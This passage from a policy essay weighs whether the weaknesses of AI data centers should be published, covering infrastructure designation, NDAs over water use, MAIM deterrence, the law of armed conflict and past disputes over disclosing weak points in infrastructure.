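Another way to get weaknesses repaired is to give the details only to the government. The United States recognizes 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, and a federal agency leads security in each. The American Security Project wants AI data centers to become the seventeenth. They now fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, and no single agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack.

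*The Invisible Backbone*, published in 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks the president to designate the whole AI sector, from chips to finished services, as critical infrastructure. Designation would bring the sector under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The lead agency could set security standards, and intelligence agencies could assess threats and share their findings with companies where the law allows. ARI mainly argues that AI companies already have commercial reasons to protect their own property but can't secure the power grid or communications networks they rely on.

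CISA has a four-part test for a new critical infrastructure sector. The sector's members must serve a common function, disrupting them could cause debilitating harm, existing arrangements must manage the risks poorly, and coordination must be likely to bring a real improvement. Neither space systems nor the bioeconomy was designated in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unusual enough.

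ARI answers that AI faces unique dangers, and it lists corrupted training data, stolen weights, the copying of a model through its answers, and the dependence of many products on a few models. These are all dangers to models. Hospitals and factories can also lose power or cooling, so the officials' objection to a separate space sector could apply to data centers too. The American Security Project's complaint about divided responsibility is a better argument for including data centers.

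Private reporting also needs legal support. A 2015 law protected companies from liability when they shared information about cyber threats with the government. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only through September 30, 2026. A company deciding whether to report a weakness would want to know that the protection will last through its discussions with the government.

Only the president and Congress can create such a channel, so creating one takes a public campaign. The campaign needs to tell legislators that nobody is in charge, but it can do this in general terms, without describing what an attacker could do.

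### Water, power and land

Residents want to know how much water and electricity a proposed data center will use, and local officials have to decide whether to approve it. Much of the public argument about data centers is about questions like these, which have nothing to do with attackers. Developers often respond with nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid the people who sign them to reveal what they learn. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a research partner found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia projects they surveyed.

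A dispute in Virginia shows what such secrecy protected. In June 2025, officials in Botetourt County announced that Google had bought land there for a possible data center. The regional water authority then blacked out the expected water use in its contracts, calling the numbers Google's proprietary information. Henri Gendreau, who founded a local news site, sued for the records and wrote about the dispute in The Roanoke Rambler's *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret*. A Google director said in an affidavit that the figures could help competitors by revealing the project's size and design. Gendreau pointed out that Google publishes the water use of its existing data centers every year.

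Judge Leisa Ciaffone ordered the Google data center records released in November 2025, finding that Google did not own an estimate of how much public water a public body would supply. The water authority had offered to report actual use once the site was running, but Ciaffone replied that information "when the ink is dry on the deal is useless". An appeals court twice declined to pause the order, and the authority released the records in February 2026, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing*. In the contracts, the authority promised 2 million gallons a day, with a possible increase to 8 million, while its largest existing customer, a bottling plant, used 260,000.

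Those figures had leaked the previous July, so for most of the dispute anyone who read the local news could already see them, including competitors and attackers. Officials would not confirm the numbers, which left residents with a poor basis for questions at a public meeting. The authority's director said in WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026) that earlier NDAs had all ended when a company announced its project, but this one continued.

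Officials in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, had information about a $3.6 billion data center that residents did not. At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the development board signed NDAs for the project, Michigan Public reports. The board approved the deal in April 2026 after little public discussion. At a town hall in June, residents learned that they would not see the environmental study either. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer, Applied Digital, acknowledged that NDAs feel "sneaky". He said the main reason for them is securities law, because plans for a new campus can move a listed company's share price and an official who traded on them could unknowingly break insider trading rules.

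That is a fair reason for confidentiality before an announcement, but not after it. Nearby West Feliciana Parish used no NDAs for a $10 billion data center and posted its water, power and land agreements online, and construction is going ahead. One case doesn't show that every developer would accept such terms, but it does show that a deal doesn't always require secrecy.

Officials are sometimes uninformed too. The Texas Tribune reports that data center projects have surprised local officials in Texas, and that a developer sued Hood County after it rejected a plan for lack of information about the water source. West Virginia let a developer redact its application for an air pollution permit as confidential business information. Residents had been trying to learn more about the project for 18 months when a court dismissed their appeals in August 2026 on jurisdictional grounds (Coyne, 2026,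 *WV Intermediate Court dismisses environmental groups’ challenges to Fundamental Data permit*).

The European Union has written this kind of secrecy into law. Large data centers must report their energy and water use, but a 2024 rule makes the figures for each site confidential. In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed the clause during a public consultation, and that the European Commission adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told them the clause could violate EU transparency rules. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap it.

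The reasons given for secrecy in these disputes almost never involve attackers. Google cited competitors, Applied Digital cited securities law, and the EU rule refers to commercial interests. The Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) adds that developers may also negotiate in secret to get a better price for land or play one location off against another. An operator could still have a sound security reason to withhold a particular document, and several state records laws already exempt assessments of how vulnerable infrastructure is to attack. But nothing in these cases suggests that water volumes or tax terms need the same exemption.

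Openness about resource use may occasionally help security too. The American Security Project found little research on the security of the water systems that data centers rely on, and no federal body that oversees the connection between the two. A council that knows how much water a site will need can at least ask what happens if the supply fails. The Botetourt case did not uncover a weakness of this kind, but it gave residents a say in a decision about their own water supply. That would count in favor of disclosure even if no repair ever followed.

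### Telling owners in private

People who favor discretion reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that someone who finds a gap at a particular site can tell the owner, and someone who worries about data centers in general can brief officials privately. For a gap at one site, telling the owner is clearly the right place to start, because the owner, unlike a newspaper reader, can send an engineer.

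A private warning works less well when the weakness is spread across many sites. If dozens of operators use the same kind of equipment, someone has to find and warn them all, and the secret may soon leak once hundreds of people know it. There may also be no obvious person or agency to warn. A data center's owner cannot repair a weakness in the public grid, and no federal agency is responsible for data centers as a group. NDAs make this worse at the local level, because a fire chief or council member who has not heard of a project cannot ask about its safety.

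Even a suitable recipient of a private warning may do nothing. Most of the evidence for this is indirect, because private warnings leave few public traces whether owners heed or ignore them. IAPS reports that after a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI decided not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker had acted alone and had no link to a foreign government. The judgment may have been correct, but nobody outside the company could test it. RAND had this kind of situation in mind when it objected to leaving security to internal teams.

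Industrial control systems, the equipment that runs pumps, generators and cooling, provide the closest thing to a test. CISA's "red teams", experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, have repeatedly found ones that an intruder could exploit. The American Security Project notes that control software with known vulnerabilities nevertheless remains in wide use. This suggests that private warnings don't work well, and it suggests nearly as strongly that public ones don't either, because a "known" software vulnerability is usually one that somebody has published. Owners can ignore both kinds of warning when nothing obliges them to act.

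Promising confidentiality does not guarantee cooperation either. People close to the European Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if each site's data became public. Yet with confidentiality in place, only 36% of eligible data centers had reported, although the law required it. The share might have been lower without confidentiality.

The threat of publicity seems to work faster, at least on local governments. A Virginia resident seeking data center water agreements sent Spotsylvania County a draft court petition, and the county quickly released three of them unredacted, according to FXBG Advance's *How Much Water Have Local Governments Promised to Data Center Companies?*. Neighboring Stafford County released its agreement the day before the hearing. The comparison is limited, because handing over a document is much easier than rebuilding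 a cooling system.

Coordinated disclosure puts the same kind of pressure on owners to make repairs. The finder tells the owner first and publishes later, usually after a repair or a deadline, so the owner has time to act and a reason to act promptly. The deadline is hard to choose for data centers. A software company can often write a fix within weeks, but a data center owner waiting for a component on years of back-order could miss any deadline short enough to create pressure. Publication would then expose a weakness that the owner was already trying to repair.

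## The case that public discussion supports deterrence and rules against attack

Repairing a weakness takes an option away from attackers, but some strategists think the great powers should keep a few such options against each other's AI data centers, and that both sides should know they exist. Others want governments to agree on rules against attacking these sites, which is hard if nobody will discuss attacks. Both groups value public discussion for its effect on governments, even if it doesn't make any data center safer.

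### Why MAIM's proponents want data centers to stay vulnerable

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in a 2025 paper about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of such a system might be able to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that the rival could not trust a promise never to try. The rival would also be in danger if the developer lost control of the system. In their view, a state facing either prospect would rather sabotage the project than wait.

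*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) reply to critics, adds that states can act on this fear. The sites needed to develop the most advanced AI are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. The threatened responses form an escalation ladder, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attack, and finally hostilities beyond AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop before the next.

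On this view, vulnerability helps keep the peace because neither side gains much by starting a bid for dominance that it can't protect. A state that suddenly fortifies its data centers might be preparing such a bid, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against fortification that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

This advice conflicts with the case for repair. Thiergart's group wants American companies to be able to reach security level 5. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, lists *not* pursuing that level among the policies that would suit someone who favors MAIM, because rivals could then see more and interfere by milder means. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a narrow target for security, which must be strong enough to stop AI from spreading to non-state groups but weak enough for countries to watch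 and sabotage each other's projects.

Fixing weaknesses conflicts less with deterrence when the attacks are cheap. If an attack can be as cheap as Harris and Harris claim, leaving the weakness open would expose a site to nearly everyone. Owners could fix it and still be vulnerable to a superpower, the only adversary MAIM concerns, because a superpower can afford more expensive attacks.

### What each side has to know

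In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has secretly built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the country is attacked. An American general who doesn't know about the machine orders an attack. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) use the film to illustrate that a threat can't deter someone who has never heard of it. Similarly, the possibility of sabotage won't restrain a government that believes its data centers are safe.

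The weakness may need to be common knowledge between the two governments, meaning that both know about it, both know that both know about it, and so on without end. A small example shows why these further levels of knowledge matter.

Suppose state A can hold back, which is worth 0 to it, or make a bid for dominance. A successful bid is worth 10, and a bid that state B sabotages costs A 5. If A thinks that B will sabotage it with probability q, a bid is worth

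10(1 − q) − 5q = 10 − 15q,

so A holds back only if q is above two thirds. Now suppose that A's data centers are vulnerable and both governments know it, but A sees only an even chance that B has found out. Even if A is sure that B would act on the knowledge, q is one half, and A makes its bid. B then carries out the sabotage, and the two states have a confrontation that a warning could have prevented.

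It may also matter whether B knows what A has learned. Suppose A learns that B knows about the weakness, and holds back, but B isn't sure that A has learned this. B sees A building something ambiguous. B would lose 3 by sabotaging it and 10 if A came to dominate, so B acts if it thinks the chance that A is making a bid for dominance is above 30%. B reasons that A would make a bid only if it were unaware of the danger. If B puts the chance of a bid at 40%, it attacks, even though A has already given up on dominance.

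A public statement removes both doubts, because each government sees the other hear it. The example's numbers are invented, though, and it assumes that sabotage works. Two officials can also make a fact common knowledge between their governments by meeting privately. Public discussion has an added benefit when the choices of people outside those governments matter too. For instance, private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, and a company that has never heard of the threat won't take it into account. Such a company needs to know that a rival state could disable its data centers, but it doesn't need to know how.

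### The precedent of the ABM Treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union publicly agreed to stay vulnerable to nuclear attack. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles each, and a later protocol cut this to one site. That was far too few interceptors to stop a full attack, so each side could be confident that the other would not risk starting one. The treaty also forbade interference with the satellites and other equipment that each side used to check compliance. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

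Barnett and Scher cite the ABM Treaty as an example of the effort that went into keeping nuclear deterrence stable. One of their research questions is whether countries could agree not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Such an agreement would keep data centers exposed to attack, much as the treaty kept cities exposed.

The ABM Treaty limited defenses and did not describe how to attack a particular city. Neither side needed to explain that, because nobody doubted that nuclear missiles worked. Sabotage of an AI project is less certain to work. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), expects most forms of it to delay a project without stopping it, and had yet to see a tabletop exercise in which even physical strikes halted AI development. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI; Barnett and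 Scher also work there.) A state that threatens sabotage therefore has more reason than a nuclear power had to prove that it can succeed, and proving it may reveal the method.

### Visibility and red lines

Abecassis argues that deterrence also needs a red line, meaning conduct that triggers a response, and that the threatening state must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. He considers MAIM circular on this point, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a state can't tell when to carry out the threat without them. To get inspections, it would have to threaten something other than dangerous AI projects, and he expects states to resist such blackmail.

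Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a foreign government may be unable to judge how dangerous an AI is even when it can see the project. Michael Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues expected each side to watch the other with near paranoia, and warned that this could end in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

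Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and is a reason to set up inspections. They also think rivals would have time to react. Their proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people, and they say that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks the recursion could happen too fast for anyone to identify and respond to.

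The two sides disagree about how well a rival can see what a data center is doing, which is a separate question from how someone could disable it. Barnett and Scher suggest early agreements against secret AI projects. They want governments to see enough to detect a forbidden project before it finishes, and point to the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance missions over each other's territory. Epoch AI's database of large sites may help a little with this, although it can't show what the chips are computing. The deterrence argument therefore supports publishing how much computing power a country has more than it supports publishing how its data centers could fail.

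A government can publish a red line, whether precise or vague, without revealing how it would respond to a violation, because the line describes what a rival must not do. Wildeford and Delaney think gradual progress offers no obvious place for a red line, so a state could advance in steps too small to provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the US power grid, though rivals may have had other reasons not to.

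The value of openness for deterrence depends on whether MAIM would work. After reviewing the arguments, Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He then gave a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed the American effort by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The figures are one person's judgment, but they suggest that this benefit is far from certain.

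### Does talk of sabotage make it acceptable?

Wildeford and Delaney observed that people regarded training AI as normal and missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale". They argued that MAIM could work only if this changed and a large enough AI project counted as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja agree and welcome the change. They write that norms should become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" a project to build superintelligence, and compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

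Hendrycks and Khoja see changing what people find acceptable as part of the purpose of discussing sabotage. That is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks a taboo on sabotage was protecting data centers. A government might use their argument to justify an attack that has nothing to do with superintelligence, and the public might object less than before. They regard the threat of sabotage as self-defense, while the RAND critics call it "unilateral and coercive".

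There is little evidence so far that such writing has weakened the taboo. Iran attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, a year after the MAIM paper appeared. But *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's stated reason was that the centers supported "the enemy’s military and intelligence activities". That is an old justification for bombing a factory or a bridge, and it doesn't depend on any theory about AI.

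People who work on AI policy have also sometimes avoided the subject of force for fear of ridicule. In an online forum discussion of the MAIM paper, a commenter from Washington policy circles praised it for explicitly including military force. The commenter was puzzled that people in AI policy seemed to rule out force without discussion, when national security officials openly accept it as a response to some cyberattacks. Another participant replied that many people in AI policy treated any mention of force as a gaffe because they had seen Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, ridiculed for writing in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a data center that violated an international moratorium on advanced AI.

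The commenter from Washington said that policymakers there would consider it a gaffe to call something a major threat and then rule out military force. Another commenter thought security officials would have received Yudkowsky's article better if it had explained how an agreement might come about, how governments would track chips and which steps would precede an attack. These are a few people's impressions, but if they are right, some of the silence about attacks on data centers came from concern for reputation and isn't evidence that experts considered the information dangerous.

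### Showing an ability without showing the method

The deterrence argument doesn't justify public discussion of how to attack data centers. Deterrence only requires rivals to know that data centers are vulnerable, and perhaps to have evidence that a particular government could exploit the weakness. Publishing the method can destroy the threat, because the other side can then repair the weakness.

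Green and Long describe this trade-off for secret military abilities in general. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a secret way of disabling missiles may not. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover even some of the ability.

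They recommend asking how hard the ability is to replace and how easily the adversary can counter it. CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the early 1980s meant to interfere with Soviet military command, is at one extreme. It was valuable and the Soviets could have countered it fairly easily, so the United States had strong reason to conceal it. The intercepted Soviet air defense conversations that the United States released in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, are at the other extreme. The ability to intercept them was hardly unique, and changing the communications system would have been slow and expensive. Green and Long (2020) similarly conclude in the longer article *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to signal a secret ability when they might be able to duplicate it and when the adversary may struggle to respond.

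If a government revealed an attack on a data center that relied on a password, the operator would change the password and the threat would be gone. A physical weakness that takes years to repair would survive publication, so a government thinking only about its main rival might decide to reveal it. But weaker states and violent groups could also read about the weakness and would have years to use it, so the weaknesses that are safest to reveal in a contest between two states may be the most dangerous to make public. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a later exchange with two critics, discusses the spread of military technology to others.

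A government can also reveal a capability while hiding how it works. Green and Long say the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The Soviets learned that the technology worked, but misleading information kept them from learning enough to defeat it. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

James Holmes of the Naval War College makes the same distinction in a review of their article (Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*). An ability, he points out, is what a force can do, and a weapon is only the tool. A navy could convince others that it can hit ships from several hundred miles away without releasing the technical data on its missile. Holmes also cites Henry Kissinger's idea that deterrence is a product:

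deterrence = capability × will × belief,

where belief is the adversary's belief in the other two. If any factor is zero, so is the result. A technical paper by independent researchers might raise belief in the capability, but it can't show that a government has the will to attack.

For the same reason, deterrence gives independent writers almost no grounds to publish a method. Publication may make the method useless if their government already has it in secret, and adds nothing to any threat the government has made if it doesn't. The best exception is when leaders refuse to believe a general warning about their own data centers, but a private briefing would be enough in that case.

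### Deterrence through resilience

Some critics of MAIM want to deter attacks by making them fail. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. He would back the pledge by hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, strengthening defenses, and building enough spare capacity to keep working after an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose deterring conflict through resilience.

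An attacker who expects to fail may not try, so under this approach a government would advertise its defenses and backups but hide locations and remaining weak points. Wildeford and Delaney mention a harsher version, in which the United States threatens massive retaliation and makes it hard for an enemy to judge where and how to strike. Deterrence therefore supports openness about weaknesses only for people who want data centers to stay vulnerable, and even they need to publicize only the general fact that data centers are vulnerable.

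Mazarr's pledge would have to be public, or at least known to both governments. The same is true of any rule against attack.

### What the law of armed conflict says

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, meaning anything that isn't a military objective. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to data centers in detail. A site would qualify if it processes military intelligence or runs an army's AI systems, but not merely because its owner has a military contract elsewhere or because it once trained a model that soldiers now run on other machines.

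Even when a site qualifies as a military objective, an attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Many data centers serve both civilian and military customers, and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective and that damage to civilian servers inside it doesn't count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must count harm to the parts that serve only civilians. Under either view, the attacker must consider injuries to people and damage to other civilian property nearby.

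Whether a strike is lawful depends on information that outsiders rarely have. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) said it depends on whether "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is genuinely serving military operations. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reported that no public information showed whether the data centers Iran struck were doing so. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) nevertheless judged the strikes likely war crimes, while Just Security considered them unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must presume an object to be civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify" the sites' military role, but an attacker has to establish that role before striking.

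The law therefore gives governments a reason to disclose what a site is used for, which is different from disclosing how it could fail. A government that publicly separated military work from civilian work would help protect the civilian sites, but it would also show an enemy which sites it may lawfully attack. UNIDIR asks whether the duty to take precautions requires such a separation, and the question is still open.

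### Can a rule protect something without naming it?

The main peacetime international rule on this subject covers cyber operations. In 2015, UN member states adopted voluntary norms that cover critical infrastructure (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under one norm, a state should not, contrary to international law, conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. The norm doesn't list specific sites, and each government decides which of its infrastructure is critical. It doesn't cover missile or drone attacks. Another norm encourages responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities and available remedies, so the same agreement discourages attacks and supports controlled disclosure of weaknesses.

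States have a poor record of following this norm. The Chinese intrusions into American utilities that CISA described in 2024 were apparently preparations for the kind of damage the norm discourages. The talks go back to a Russian proposal in 1998 and moved to a new UN forum, the Global Mechanism, in 2025. RUSI's *UN Norms* credits the talks with bringing cyberspace under existing international law but concludes that new ideas are needed. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* predicts that other states will follow Iran's example in carrying out physical attacks.

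Older agreements show that a rule protecting sites from attack needs to reveal little about them publicly. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations by naming the type of structure, without listing locations or describing how one might fail. India and Pakistan share more under their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every January they exchange lists of the facilities and their coordinates, but they don't publish them. A government sometimes has to tell a rival where a protected site is, because the rival can't spare a building it doesn't know about, but the government doesn't have to tell anyone else.

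The proposals made since the strikes in the Gulf mostly concern types of infrastructure rather than particular facilities. Calum Inverarity of the Open Data Institute wants an international legal framework for data centers and undersea cables (Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*). SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, holds that data centers should not be lawful targets and wants governments, operators and their corporate customers to take precautions to keep them from becoming such targets. UNIDIR suggests using the Global Mechanism to discuss dual-use sites and is helping to develop voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. None of these proposals requires describing a weak point.

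The case for a new rule requires evidence of harm. Inverarity describes failures at banks, payment firms and a taxi service after the strikes because those failures show why the sites are worth protecting. An adversary could read the same list as a reason to attack. But people whose banking apps had stopped working already knew about the failures, so omitting the failures from the argument would hide very little.

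To check compliance, inspectors would need not only a description of the harm but also details that operators and their customers keep secret. Stratheia's *The Algorithm Has No Geneva Convention*, an opinion piece, points out that nobody can verify whether a commercial site is hosting military work at a given moment. A related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China track AI chips and verify their use. Governments could share such records with inspectors confidentially, as India and Pakistan do with their lists. Getting them to share the records at all would be harder, because a state that uses commercial data centers for military work would have to admit which ones it uses or falsely claim that it uses none.

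## Earlier disputes over publishing the weak points of infrastructure

Sharing records only with inspectors makes sense if an adversary would learn something new from their publication. Americans have argued since 2001 about how often that happens, mostly over maps, food, nuclear fuel and the power grid. Enough time has passed to examine the outcomes, but they are harder to interpret than either side tends to admit.

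### How much federal maps could tell an attacker

After September 11, US agencies took maps and other geographic data offline, often hurriedly and with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the military and the intelligence services, then commissioned RAND to study whether such data could help someone attack the country's infrastructure. *Mapping the Risks* (2004) compared what attackers would need to know with what federal agencies had published.

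One group of researchers worked out what information attackers would need by planning hypothetical attacks on a range of targets and estimating the damage. Another group searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs, offices and initiatives that published geographic information. From these it picked the 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain something sensitive, so sensitive material should be rarer in federal data as a whole than in the sample.

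The mapping experts first went through the datasets without consulting the people who had planned the attacks. They thought 493 datasets, or 78%, might contain something relevant, usually a location. The two groups then rated every dataset together for usefulness. A "high" rating meant an attacker could not do without the information, and no dataset received it. They rated 36 datasets (5.7%) "medium", meaning possibly useful but not necessary. Another 205 contained information that might be nice to have.

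The researchers then tested whether the information was unique by looking for it in other sources, including local governments, companies, trade journals and what a visitor could see from outside the fence. A diving magazine, the page of a geologists' tour and a television episode contained details about one offshore oil platform that were missing from the federal website. Only four datasets (0.6%) were both useful and hard to find elsewhere. Agencies had already withdrawn those four or put them behind passwords, along with 35 others that scored lower.

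The fall from 78% to under 1% is the best measurement so far of how often information that is relevant to an attacker would add little to what they could already learn. Rumsfeld's only test was whether information might help an adversary, and most of the sample would have met it.

RAND attributed the result to the many choices attackers have. Finding a target is easy because so many sources give locations. Planning an attack requires current details about the inside of a site and its guards, which attackers would rather get by watching the site or asking someone who knows the industry. An attacker who lacks a detail can choose another target or a cruder plan, and the researchers expected most attackers to settle for whatever was good enough. They concluded that withholding information would probably make little difference by itself, though it could add to strong physical protection. They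 made an exception for data that reveals a little-known choke point in a power or telecommunications network.

### What the ratings leave out

Advocates of openness took more from the study than it supports. Moulton (2004), in *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, wrote that it had shown the removals to be "unnecessary and unproductive". The researchers said they could not rule out that federal data gave attackers a special benefit. The only four datasets rated high on both tests were among those the agencies had restricted, so at least a few of the removals may have been right. The researchers had to rate two of those four without access to them.

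A larger limit is that the researchers rated datasets one at a time and did not study the effect of combining them, so datasets that are useful only in combination would each get a low score. There is a hint of this in the results, where about 40% of the 70 datasets with low or medium significance were tools for combining and comparing information about sites. However, RAND thought an attacker could reproduce most of these tools with some simple analysis.

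The uniqueness test has a related flaw. If a county and a federal agency both publish the same plan, neither copy is unique, so each publisher can justify keeping its copy public, even if removing both would make the plan hard to get. The test is useful for a single publisher's decision, but it can't show whether the public record as a whole helps attackers.

Finally, the ratings are specialists' judgments, and specialists may find engineering textbooks easier to use than most attackers would. Nobody checked the ratings against what real attackers had looked for.

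### A dissertation that apparently stayed private

Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University, produced the sort of map that falls under RAND's exception. His dissertation linked every business and industrial sector of the American economy to the fiber-optic network connecting them. *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat*, a front-page Washington Post story (Blumenfeld, 2003), reported that Gorman's professor had once called the work "tedious and unimportant". By then, companies wanted to seize it and government officials wanted to suppress it. Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much* reported that some security experts thought the dissertation should be burned or classified, even though all the data came from public websites.

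Other people wanted to use the map. On the day of the Post story, Adam Kujawski wrote to a mailing list of network operators that such a map would be very useful for finding providers and asking them for quotes. *Backbone Infrastructure and Secrecy* (Mauch, 2003) preserves the message. A customer that buys service from two companies in case one fails might also want to check whether both run their cables along the same route.

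A month later a blackout hit much of the northeastern United States and part of Canada, with no attacker involved. On the same list, Sean Donelan asked whether it was better to know about such vulnerabilities and act on them, or to keep them secret until they failed. *Did Sean Gorman's maps show the cascading vulnerability in Ohio?* (McBurnett, 2003) records the exchange. Gorman had mapped communications, not power lines, so his maps might not have helped. But Donelan's question was fair, because secrecy about a weak point also hides it from people who worry about storms, accidents and bad maintenance.

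Gorman finished the degree and later founded a mapping company, and the detailed map apparently never became public. We therefore can't infer from the case what publishing it would have done, however few attacks on the network there have been since. But a national newspaper reported on its front page that one student with a laptop could build such a map from open sources. In Bostrom's terms, the objectors contained a data hazard while the dispute spread an idea hazard. There is also no record of anyone repairing the weak points, which is unsurprising because the people who might have asked for repairs couldn't see the map.

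### A paper on the milk supply

In May 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish a model of how terrorists could poison the US milk supply, by Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the journal not to publish it. His letter called the paper a "road map for terrorists" (Progressive Grocer, *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*). The journal held the paper for four weeks and released it on June 28 (McCook, *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*). It made no substantive changes (Check 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*).

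Bruce Alberts, the president of the Academy, applied something close to a test of marginal value. In an editorial quoted in Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*, he wrote that the article contained nothing important for a terrorist that wasn't already available on the web, and that it could help with defense. The department was not persuaded. Its spokesman said in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences. This applies the externality argument to publishers, since a journal that would bear none of the damage may be too willing to print.

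Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association thought Alberts was considering the wrong readers. In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), he argued that the danger also comes from copycats and disturbed people, who may know much less than an organized terrorist. The government's objection had helped to make the story news, and more than 500 newspapers carried it, so many such people could have seen it.

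Wein hoped the paper would prompt the food industry to act. Detlefsen said the industry hadn't needed prompting, because the Food and Drug Administration had raised the same danger with it in 2002. According to Detlefsen, dairies had since put better seals on tankers, restricted access to their plants and taken steps in pasteurization that substantially removed the threat. A trade association has an obvious interest in saying this, but no one on record attributes any fix to the paper.

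The dispute also shows how secrecy can make public analysis less accurate. Detlefsen said that Wein had based an assumption about pasteurization on research into other foods, and that government studies of milk contradicted that assumption. Wein could hardly have used those studies, because they were not public. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, separately challenged the assumption that terrorists could easily get the toxin. If the critics are right, the paper overstated the danger, and an attacker who trusted it would have been misled too.

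### What quiet years can show

Attacks like the one described in the milk paper were very rare before it was published, so the fact that nobody carried it out does not settle the dispute. Leitenberg, writing for the Institute of Medicine, counted only two cases since 1945 in which anyone had deliberately put a germ or toxin into American food, or about one every 30 years.

Suppose publication had no effect on this rate, or suppose it doubled the rate to one every 15 years. If attacks come at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

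e^(−*rt*).

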